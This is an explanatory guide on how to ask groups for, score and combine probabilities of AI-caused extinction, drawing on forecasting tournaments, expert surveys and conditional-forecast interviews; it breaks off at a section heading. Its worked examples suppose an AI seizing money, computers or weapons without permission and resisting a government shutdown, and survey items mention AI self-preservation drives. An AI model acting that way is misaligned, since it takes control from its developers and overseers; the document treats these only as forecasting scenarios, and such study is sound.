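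A year later Karger described a large experiment, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, that compared ways of asking people questions whose answers researchers already know. After a few hundred participants, some ways seemed to give more accurate answers than others, but he didn't know whether the difference would last. The institute does not appear to have published the results.

Karger demonstrated the approach on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez. She guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. When he told her that the chance for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. The example raised her answer and made it more accurate, so examples don't always lower people's estimates. But this was one person answering one question, and Karger said he didn't know whether examples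 help on average.

Perfors and Van Dam give a reason to distrust fine distinctions between tiny probabilities. They asked 519 Americans to choose between two gambles that could add to or wipe out a small bonus. For some people, one gamble had no chance of losing everything, and they slightly preferred it. For others, the safer gamble had a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing everything, and most of them chose the other one, which offered bigger gains but was fifteen times as likely to wipe them out. They seem to have noticed that both gambles were risky but ignored how risky each one was. The average bonus was less than a dollar, so people might be more careful when their lives are at stake. Still, a convener shouldn't give much weight to the difference between an answer of 1 in 100,000 and one of 1 in a million.

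Stan Pinsent, in a comment on Morris's post, suggests asking in steps. Participants first say whether the chance is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on, and then narrow the range. He also suggests showing people what their answers imply. For example, someone who puts extinction from any biological cause at 1% and extinction from natural pandemics at 0.8% has implied that nature accounts for 80% of the biological risk, and may want to change one of the numbers. Both suggestions are easy to carry out, and neither requires a list of examples that might influence people's answers.

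### Recording how firm a number is

Two participants can both write 10% but differ greatly in how far their estimates might move. One may have studied the subject for years and would be surprised to end up outside the range from 5% to 20%. The other may have thought about it for ten minutes and could end up almost anywhere.

The simplest remedy is a confidence rating. At Harvard, Kestin and Soares asked people to rate their confidence in their answer on a five-point scale, from a pure guess to a "firm, unchangeable view". The average rose from 2.72 before the event to 3.02 after it, with the largest rise (0.80) among people who had known only a little about the subject. A one-hour event can hardly have made newcomers good judges of AI risk, so the rating probably measures how clear people feel about a question as well as how much they know. The label "unchangeable" also fails to distinguish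 people who have strong evidence from people who are stubborn. A deliberation about what would change people's minds should instead ask how much they think they could still learn.

Participants can convey more with a lower and an upper bound than with a single figure, provided that everyone knows what the bounds mean. For a yes-or-no claim, the organisers could write: "Suppose you spent a year studying this question. Give a low and a high figure such that you are 90% sure your credence would end up between them." Someone who has studied the subject might write 5% and 20%, and a newcomer 0.1% and 60%.

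Bounds are easier to check when the question is about a quantity, such as the length of task that an AI system can complete. About 80% of a calibrated person's 80% ranges should contain the true value. *Lay understanding of probability distributions* (2014) found that lay people describe a spread of possible values more accurately with a graphical method than with the standard questions, even after the researchers had cleaned up the answers to those questions.

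A more ambitious proposal comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability mixes up randomness with ignorance. Lohn illustrates this by asking how likely you are to roll a star on a six-sided die when you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three.

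- One side certainly has a star, so the evidence in favour is 1/6, or 17%. Lohn calls this **belief**, which here has a narrower meaning than credence.
- Two sides certainly have no star, so the evidence against is 2/6. What remains is 4/6, or 67%, which Lohn calls **plausibility**.
- The gap between the two is 3/6. It represents ignorance about the three hidden sides.

Lohn writes this as a triplet of certainty for, certainty against and ignorance: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. To get a probability, he divides the evidence for by the total evidence for and against, which gives 1/3, or 33%. This assumes that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen. If you think instead that each hidden side is equally likely to have a star or be blank, the probability is 1/6 + 1/2 × 3/6, or 42%. The two answers use the same evidence and differ only in what they assume about the hidden sides.

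Lohn applies this to the 2023 adversarial collaboration, in which the concerned group began at about 25% and the sceptics at about 0.1%. The two groups could have had exactly the same belief in catastrophe, because a triplet of [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives a probability of 25% and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives 0.1%. They would then agree on how strong the evidence for catastrophe is, but disagree on how strong the evidence against it is and how much is unknown. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups thought this, since nobody asked them. If a convener did ask and found this pattern, the group could skip the arguments for catastrophe and discuss the evidence against it.

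To collect these figures, he recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. A convener could ask participants to divide 100 points among "evidence for", "evidence against" and "unknown".

The method has drawbacks. People have had less practice with these measures than with probabilities, and the answers are still guesses about something that nobody can measure. Experts' triplets are also hard to combine. Suppose one expert answers [0.15, 0.85, 0] and another [0.2, 0.8, 0]. One standard rule gives a combined plausibility of 4%, while another, which treats disagreement between experts as ignorance, gives 32%. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming. The problem is smaller in a deliberation, because the organisers can show the group everyone's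 triplets without combining them.

### The case against asking for a "p(doom)"

People informally call their probability that AI will lead to catastrophe their "p(doom)". In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore such numbers. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no earlier events resemble extinction by AI. Astronomers can use physics and the frequency of small impacts to calculate the risk from large asteroids, but no comparable theory covers AI. That leaves personal judgement, and the judgements in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of 100 or more.

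A good track record doesn't solve this, because mistakes about rare events barely change a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better Brier score. Someone who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million is wrong by a factor of 10,000, but loses only 0.0001 points on average.

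Narayanan and Kapoor also think that stating the numbers communicates little, because experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then read as vague fears. Experts were bewildered, for example, when Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of catastrophe at about 15%.

Supporters of forecasting rightly point out that people can forecast events well without close precedents. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes US government tournaments from 2011 to 2015 in which thousands of volunteers put probabilities on one-off events, such as who would become president of Russia. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this, and also approve of forecasting AI milestones. Researchers can also test people's judgement of small probabilities by asking about bee stings and lightning, where the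 true frequency is known, so they don't have to wait for a huge number of outcomes. But being good at estimating the risk of bee stings doesn't show that someone is good at estimating the risk from AI, so the objection about precedents still stands for extinction.

Another reply is that policymakers can't avoid the judgement by refusing to state it. One reader of the essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor use a number themselves when they say Khan's 15% is about a thousand times too high to count as optimism. That puts their limit for an optimist at around 0.015%, and a reader learns more about their view from that number than from the word "optimist".

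Their case is strong against presenting a group's median as a measurement of the danger, but much weaker against asking for credences in a deliberation, where people use the numbers to find out who disagrees and about what. Until Khan gave a number, for example, an audience would have assumed that she was hardly worried.

### Matching the scale to the audience

For a random sample of citizens, the best starting point is a percentage box that accepts decimals, with an "I don't know" button and a printed scale that shows words beside the numbers. Anyone who answers below 1% can then choose between "1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000", "1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000" and so on. If the organisers show examples, they should include both likely and rare events, so that the examples don't all push answers in the same direction. Asking participants for a lower and an upper bound is enough to record how firm their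 number is.

Experts and experienced forecasters can answer in percentages or as "1 in X", whichever they prefer, as long as the organisers convert the answers to one scale. It's worth asking them to divide 100 points between evidence for, evidence against and unknown, because they are more likely to be able to explain the split.

In a lecture hall with only 20 minutes, asking people to choose from ranges may be the only practical method. The ranges should be narrower at both ends, for example with separate options for under 0.1%, 0.1–1% and 1–5%, and matching options near 100%.

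Whatever the audience, the organisers should randomly assign participants to one of two answer formats for the claims about extinction. With 80 people, 40 could answer in percentages and 40 in "1 in X". Both groups should see the same examples, or none, and everyone should keep the same format when they answer again after the discussion. Splitting the participants means each median rests on half as many people, but without the split, nobody can tell how much the format affected the result. If one group's median is 3% and the other's is 1 in 5,000, the organisers should publish both and treat neither as what the participants believe. The changes in credence after the discussion may be more reliable than the credences themselves. If credences rise by a similar amount in log odds in both groups, the format is unlikely to be the reason.

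## Collecting and comparing first estimates

Participants should give their first credences alone and in writing, before anyone speaks and before they see anyone else's number.

One reason to collect first estimates privately, before discussion, is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number heard. If a list of rare events could help pull the public's estimate of AI-caused extinction from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a confident participant who says "30%" can probably move people too. Participants may also defer to expertise. A teacher who thinks 15% and hears a computer scientist say 1% may drop her figure without having heard an argument. Others will hide an unusual answer because they don't want to look foolish.

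When participants copy the first speaker's estimate, the group loses information it can't get back. Suppose each of 25 people makes an error of about 10 points, in a random direction. If they answer independently, most of the errors cancel and their average is typically off by about 2 points (10 divided by the square root of 25). If 24 of them copy the first speaker, the average is off by about 10 points, and their agreement makes it look more reliable than it is.

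Participants should also give their first estimate before they see any briefing that contains numbers. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the background notes on AI risk listed seven earlier forecasts, and four of them were 5%. The median of the AI experts' first estimates was 6%. The similarity may be a coincidence, but there is no longer any way to check whether the notes influenced the estimates.

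### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Participants send their estimates and reasons to a facilitator, who sends everyone an anonymous summary, usually with the median, the spread and the main arguments. Participants then revise their answers in private, and the facilitator repeats the cycle until the answers stop changing much. Participants don't know who wrote what, so a person's reputation can't make a weak argument more persuasive.

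The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. Participants look into the question and give their first estimates. They then see the group's answers and discuss the reasons for them, in person or online. After each person gives a second estimate, the organisers combine these mathematically, so the group doesn't have to agree on a figure.

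Suppose five people estimate the probability that the human population will fall below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a direct cause, and answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. In a Delphi round, the man who answered 60% learns that the median is 5%. He might drop to 15% because the others' reasons convinced him, or because he felt like the odd one out. An IDEA facilitator would ask the whole group for the best arguments for a very high answer and a very low one. The group might then discover that he had misread the claim and counted futures in which AI rules over billions of living people, a mistake he can quickly correct.

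Delphi limits the influence of status better than IDEA does and works by email, but it is slow and participants can't question each other. IDEA suits a one-day event, as long as the facilitator keeps names off the answers and doesn't let the most senior person speak first. With either procedure, people move towards the middle of the group's estimates once they know it, so a narrower spread doesn't by itself show that the estimates are accurate. Organisers should ask everyone who changes an answer to write down why.

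*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) reports that even teams of superforecasters struggle to guard against excessive conformity. It recommends the Delphi practice of collecting each member's judgement and reasons before a team talks.

### Rewarding honest answers

Organisers can reward accuracy with money or recognition, provided that the scoring rule makes honesty the best policy. The Brier score does this, but it hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. Karger and colleagues therefore prefer a logarithmic score for existential risks:

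log score = ln(f)

Here f is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect score is 0 and every other score is negative.

Suppose Ines gives an event a 1% chance and Jonas gives it 0.01%. If it happens, their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.9998, which are almost the same, but their log scores are −4.6 and −9.2. If it doesn't happen, both have log scores close to 0. Suppose also that Jonas privately agrees with Ines and wrote 0.01% only to seem level-headed. Given his real credence of 1%, writing 0.01% makes his expected Brier score 1% worse and his expected log score about 65% worse. The log score therefore gives him a much stronger reason to be honest.

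Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity, which no later success can offset. The threat of this may be a useful warning to professionals, but at a public event one careless answer could ruin a team's total. Organisers should therefore score an answer of 0% as a small probability, such as 1 in a million.

Some scholars want to penalize forecasters more for underestimating an existential risk than for overestimating it, since ignoring a real danger is the worse mistake. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters would then have a reason to exaggerate and would lose credibility. Karger and colleagues would leave the asymmetry to policymakers, who can decide to act on a small probability. Their argument applies equally to a deliberation, where participants need to know what the others believe before they discuss how cautious to be.

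Scoring rules don't help with a claim about 2100, because the forecasters won't be alive to collect the prize. Reciprocal scoring instead judges forecasts against other people's answers. In Karger and colleagues' version, organisers randomly divide accurate forecasters into two teams and reward each team for predicting the other's median. If the teams can't confer and don't know each other's views, a team's best strategy is to work out the answer carefully and assume that the other team will do the same. In an earlier experiment, forecasters who predicted each other's forecasts were often as accurate as those who predicted the events themselves.

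That experiment covered short-range questions, and the reasoning fails if a team can guess the other's answer without thinking about the claim. For example, anyone who has read that superforecasters put AI-caused extinction at 0.38% can give that figure as their guess. The method also cannot expose a mistake that both teams share. Two teams of astronomers in 1400 would have predicted each other's views almost perfectly, even though both wrongly believed that the Sun orbits the Earth.

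A deliberation can use such predictions more modestly, to find out how well participants know each other's views. Each person writes down a credence and a guess at the group's median. If the true median is 3%, someone who answers 30% and guesses 3% knows that she is in a minority, but someone who answers 30% and guesses 25% doesn't realise how far he is from the group. The organisers should measure errors in the guesses in log odds, because a guess of 0.3% is closer to 3% in percentage points than a guess of 6%, but it is wrong by a factor of ten rather than two.

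### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament combined private first estimates with months of discussion and several kinds of reward. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters, made up of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields such as AI, biosecurity and nuclear war. All forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions.

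Karger described the four stages in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published. Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and finally each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them, which produced more than 5 million words. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring.

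These were the final medians for 2100. In the rows on AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that subject.

| Before 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | About 0.004% |
| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years, any cause | 20% | 9% |
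| The same, caused by AI | 12% | 2% |

The two groups agreed about asteroids and other natural causes, which suggests that the experts don't simply give higher numbers for everything. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and both groups could start from those estimates. When there are no such estimates, people may rely on a general sense of how fragile the world is. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and biological risks.

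Few people changed their minds, even among the most active. The AI experts' median for AI-caused extinction halved but was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger puts little weight on this convergence. The statistical test behind it treats the forecasts as independent, although teammates had been talking for months. News about AI safety at the time may also have reassured the experts. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts left, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so dropout alone could move a median. Organisers who compare medians before and after a discussion should include only the people who answered both times.

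The format was partly responsible. Participants exchanged written comments on a website, and nobody stepped in when two of them got stuck. Karger recalls experts who based their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters who replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. Such exchanges were unproductive, but pointing out a forgotten fact sometimes changed a forecast. One participant wrote that replies often took more than a week, by which point he had forgotten the question, and that his teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

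Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer another explanation: participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions about the distant future, where they would not soon be proved wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, and that these people also overestimated others' long-range forecasts.

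Extreme long-range forecasts are weak evidence of bias, because someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2050s should be alarmed about 2100 but not about 2024. Misjudging other people's views is harder to justify, though people of all opinions tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. A convener can correct this error within minutes by showing everyone the group's first answers.

Participants who predicted others' forecasts well gave lower estimates of every extinction risk, but their skill at this may not be a reason to trust those estimates. Superforecasters did better on this measure because they were good at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, and they predicted experts' forecasts no better than the experts did. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have compared forecasts for years, so their advantage may come from knowing how one another forecast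 rather than from insight into AI.

Neither group was a representative sample. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members have long worried about AI. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. Some of the most alarmed experts may also have stayed out, preferring to spend the time reducing the danger. These biases don't cancel in any predictable way, and Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two medians.

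### How the forecasts had held up by 2025

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a check of the tournament's near-term accuracy, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* By then, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The paper lists the probabilities that each group had given to four AI results that came true. Three are scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

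| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, and overestimated progress in green technology. For example, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

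Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favours such formulas.

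The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to trust, but it found no significant correlation between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their long-range estimates. The AI results are a good reason to give the experts more weight on the pace of progress, but the four results are not independent, because the same wave of improvements produced them all. None of them measures whether advanced AI would be dangerous. A more relevant test will come in 2030, when one question will be settled by whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

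Forecasters kept underestimating AI after the check came out. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert on its panel predicted in late 2025 that AI would reach 14% accuracy on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed, though the measure is noisy because 33% was only five problems out of 15. Organisers could show participants this record after they give their first private estimates and before they revise any claim about near-term AI.

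### Averaging without hiding the disagreement

In the 2025 check, the median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 84th. Combining answers is therefore useful for short-range claims, but organisers have to choose how to combine them, and the choice matters a great deal for small probabilities.

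Take the five credences from the earlier example: 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. Their mean is 17.2% and their median is 5%. A third option is the geometric mean of odds. The organisers turn each credence into odds, multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root and turn the result back into a probability:

(0.0010 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 1.5)^(1/5) ≈ 0.046, which is a probability of about 4.4%

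This is the same as averaging the log-odds of the answers. The table shows how each figure changes when one person changes an answer.

| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five answers | 17.2% | 5% | 4.4% |
| The lowest becomes 1 in a million | 17.2% | 5% | 1.1% |
| The highest becomes 99% | 25.0% | 5% | 9.6% |

The mean depends heavily on the highest answer, with one person contributing 12 of the 17.2 points. It is still the right figure for calculating expected deaths if each of the five is equally likely to be correct. The geometric mean of odds also reflects how low the low answers are. If new evidence leads everyone to multiply their odds by ten, the group's odds also rise tenfold, taking its probability from 4.4% to about 31%. But a single answer of 0% makes the result 0%. The median is the safest headline figure for a public event because one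 extreme answer, whether sincere or not, cannot move it far. The organisers should announce which average they will use before they see the answers, since with these five people they could otherwise choose between results ranging from 4.4% to 17.2%.

An average doesn't show how much people disagree. Five people who answer 4%, 5%, 5%, 5% and 6% have the same median as five whose answers are spread widely around 5%, but they have far less to discuss. If 20 people say 0.1% and another 20 say 20%, the median is about 10%, which nobody believes. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median was 3%, but all but two of the 29 experts' estimates ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, and the other two were much lower.

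The organisers should therefore show every answer as an unnamed dot on a log-odds line, with the median marked. If they invited both experts and members of the public, each group should have its own colour. Participants can then see whether they are split into two camps, spread widely or mostly in agreement with a few dissenters. They can also find their own dot without revealing it.

### Comparing answers on agreement scales

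If an event also asks people to agree or disagree with statements, those answers need a different kind of comparison. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, about nine such statements. The survey defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The last three columns below give each group's average answer, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

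| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
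| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

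Organisers should publish the share of people who chose each option, because an average can hide disagreement. On "too far away to worry about", 42% agreed and the answers varied widely, but the overall average of 2.98 makes the group look neutral.

They should also look at which answers go together. Field found that people who thought future AIs would be mere tools were also more likely to think that the risks are overstated and that humans can always switch AIs off. People who believed AIs would have self-preservation drives tended to be more concerned about catastrophe. Field calls these two worldviews AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent". People with the tool view tended to want AGI sooner.

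Certain beliefs tend to occur together, but the correlations don't sort the experts into two camps. 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both statements if everyone answered both. These people may think that the risk is real but smaller than others say. They wouldn't fit on either side if a convener divided participants into a "tool" side and an "agent" side.

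Field also asked how well the experts knew eight technical terms. All of them knew at least a little about machine-learning algorithms, but 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Similarly, 58% had at most heard of "scalable oversight", which means ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people. Only 15% of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

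Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than from disagreement with it. That is possible, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, and the sample included some safety researchers, who both know the terms and worry about the risk. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks are overstated was also modest, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, so experts interested in safety may be overrepresented.

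An experiment within the survey tested whether reading would change experts' minds. Field randomly gave each expert one of four short passages and asked for their views on the nine statements before and after they read it. One passage, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, summarised the case for worrying about AI's goals. Another was Bill Joy's older warning about technology in general, and a third was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The control was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the passages had similar effects.

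The experiment was too limited to show that arguments don't persuade experts. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The passages took less than five minutes to read, and participants couldn't ask the writers questions. The agreement scale could also have hidden small changes in credence.

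## Asking what evidence would change a credence

The passages Field gave AI experts hardly changed their views. A convener can instead ask participants what would change their views, but many people struggle to answer "What would change your mind?" without preparation.

The psychologist Deanna Kuhn asked 160 people, aged 14 to 69, why prisoners return to crime, children fail at school and workers lose their jobs. She then asked whether any fact or evidence would prove them wrong. According to *The Skills of Argument by Deanna Kuhn*, Baron's (1992) review of her book, only about half of the answers identified any. Some people proposed a remedy instead of evidence, and others said that no counterargument would affect them. In *Counterarguments* (1991), Kuhn adds that some could name a rival theory but nothing that would count against their own.

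Baron points out that some people may have misunderstood the question. If so, practice should help, and the five philosophy graduate students in the study answered every question successfully. Familiarity with the subject made no difference, so a convener shouldn't assume that AI experts will find the question easy.

The question should also be about one specific claim. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* notes that when a survey asks about revising "a belief", people can think of one that is easy to revise, such as which supermarket has the better deli counter, rather than a harder one, such as whether they voted for the right president.

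Even when the claim is specific, participants tend to give answers that are vague ("if AI got out of control") or dramatic ("if an AI seized a nuclear arsenal"). Nobody can check a vague answer, and a dramatic one is checkable but nearly useless because the event is so unlikely. Suppose a participant puts AI-caused extinction at 10%, gives the seizure a 1 in 1,000 chance and would go to 90% if it happened. It almost certainly won't happen, and if it doesn't, her credence should fall only to 9.9%.

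A usable answer contains an observable event, a date, the probability of the event, and the person's credence if the event happens and if it doesn't. Here is one from an invented participant, Kavita, who also gives a 10% chance that the human population will fall below 5,000 before 2100 with AI as a direct cause.

| Part of the answer | Kavita's answer |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI system takes control of money, computers or weapons without its developer's permission, at a cost of over $5 million |
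| Date | By 31 December 2030 |
| Probability of the event, P(c) | 20% |
| Credence in extinction if it happens | 30% |
| Credence in extinction if it doesn't | 5% |

### The one-hour interview

McCaslin and colleagues developed an interview that leads people to say what evidence would change their credence. They interviewed experts and superforecasters one at a time, and published a script with target times.

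| Minutes | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 | Introduction |
| 5–10 | Initial credence, suitable dates and driving forces |
| 15–20 | First event |
| 10–15 | Second event, at a later date |
| 10–15 | Third event, later still |
| 5 | Closing questions |

The interviewer began by showing a conditional tree, a diagram that links near-term events to the main claim and shows how each event would change the person's credence. Interviewees needed about ten minutes to grasp the basics. The interviewer also told them that their answers were confidential and that they would receive $1,000 if their interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

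The interviewer then asks for the person's overall credence, P(U), without asking for reasons. People who dislike giving numbers sometimes offer a "rough" or "provisional" one. The interviewer should press for a single figure, though one interviewee would say only that the chance was above 0.1% and below 50%. An answer such as "very probable, if we do nothing" is also inadequate, because it is conditional.

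Next, the interviewer asks what will drive the probability up or down over the coming decades. Suppose Kavita says that companies are letting AI systems act with less and less supervision. The interviewer can use her answer to follow her later reasoning, and can return to it if she runs out of ideas.

She then spends 5 to 10 minutes brainstorming events that could happen by 2030 and would raise her credence the most. She must think each event is at least 10% likely. If her credence is already very high, the interviewer can ask for events that would lower it. The interviewer leaves silences for her to fill and avoids leading questions. If she hasn't mentioned deception, for example, "How would you describe that?" is better than "Would you describe that as deception?"

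The interviewer reads the list back, and Kavita chooses the best event. She can join two events with "and" or "or", as long as the result is still a yes-or-no question. The interviewer asks how likely the event is, P(c), and then what her credence in extinction would be if it happened, P(U|c). The interviewer adds the event and this conditional credence to the tree while she watches.

The interviewer then repeats these steps for a later date, supposing that the first event has happened. Kavita might name a government trying and failing to shut down such a system by 2040. She gives this a 25% chance if the 2030 event has occurred, and says it would raise her credence from 30% to 60%. At the end, the interviewer asks who has influenced her views most, and whom she disagrees with but respects.

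Interviewees don't have to write resolution criteria. In the study, a separate team turned their ideas into precise questions, using notes that the interviewer completed within an hour of the conversation.

A convener's ready-made list of events works better as a supplement, after participants have named their own, though starting with the list could save time. People who disagree often see the world differently, as *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* argues, so a list based on one person's view may leave out events that matter to another.

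### What worked and what failed

McCaslin and colleagues thought the open-ended talk about driving forces warmed people up, and that the drawing helped. Most experts were happy to give up to about an hour. Several said that moving through successive dates made them think in new ways.

The interviewers often ran out of time, which is unsurprising given that the script's upper limits add up to 70 minutes. They had also asked interviewees to rank other people's events, but stopped because it took too long. Dropping the third event would save another 10 to 15 minutes.

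Another problem was that the initial dates, 2030, 2050 and 2070, made little sense to interviewees who expected AI to transform the world much sooner. Interviews with those people produced less useful material. Later interviewees chose their own dates.

Some people, mostly older professors, wouldn't fit their thoughts into the format. The question writers then found it hard, and sometimes impossible, to turn what these people had said into a question.

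Interviewees also drifted towards dramatic, unlikely events, despite the 10% minimum. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that their technique encouraged this. Their script has interviewers ask for the event that would "most" increase a person's credence, which favours events with a large effect over likely ones. The researchers forgot to ask for P(c) in the original interviews and later said that they should have. Asking for it would have exposed events that the interviewee thought had almost no chance of happening. A higher minimum, such as 20%, might also help, since people may treat 10% as the target.

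All of this experience comes from experts and skilled forecasters, so the interview may need more time or simpler steps with members of the public.

### Checking that the numbers fit together

Kavita gave three numbers in the interview: 10% for extinction, 20% for the event and 30% for extinction if the event happens. Together they determine the fourth. Imagine 100 possible futures that match her credences. The event happens in 20 of them, and 6 of those 20 end in extinction. She expects 10 extinctions in all, so the other 4 must fall among the 80 futures without the event, and 4 out of 80 is 5%. In symbols:

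P(U|not c) = (P(U) − P(c) × P(U|c)) / (1 − P(c)) = (10% − 0.2 × 30%) / 0.8 = 5%

The result passes the check, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

If one of two answers to a question would raise your credence, the other must lower it. Otherwise you would expect your credence to go up whatever you learned, and you should raise it now. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Nesov, Ruby and colleagues add that the rise and the fall must be equal once each is multiplied by its probability. Kavita's credence has a 20% chance of rising by 20 points and an 80% chance of falling by 5, so both products are 4 points.

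An event can also lower a credence. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues on the 2023 adversarial collaboration, gives the example of a worried participant who starts at 25% and names an event with a 20% chance of happening. Her credence would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't.

The rule concerns what a person expects beforehand, so a credence can still move steadily in one direction. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis 2023) defends forecasters whose estimates show this pattern. Suppose Kavita thinks the event is equally likely to happen in each of the four years from 2027 to 2030, with a 5% chance for each. If it doesn't happen in any of them, her credence in extinction should fall from 10% to 8.9%, 7.8%, 6.5% and finally 5%. She can predict that it will probably fall each year, but the small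 chance of a jump to 30% balances the likely small fall.

### Putting an incoherent answer back to the person

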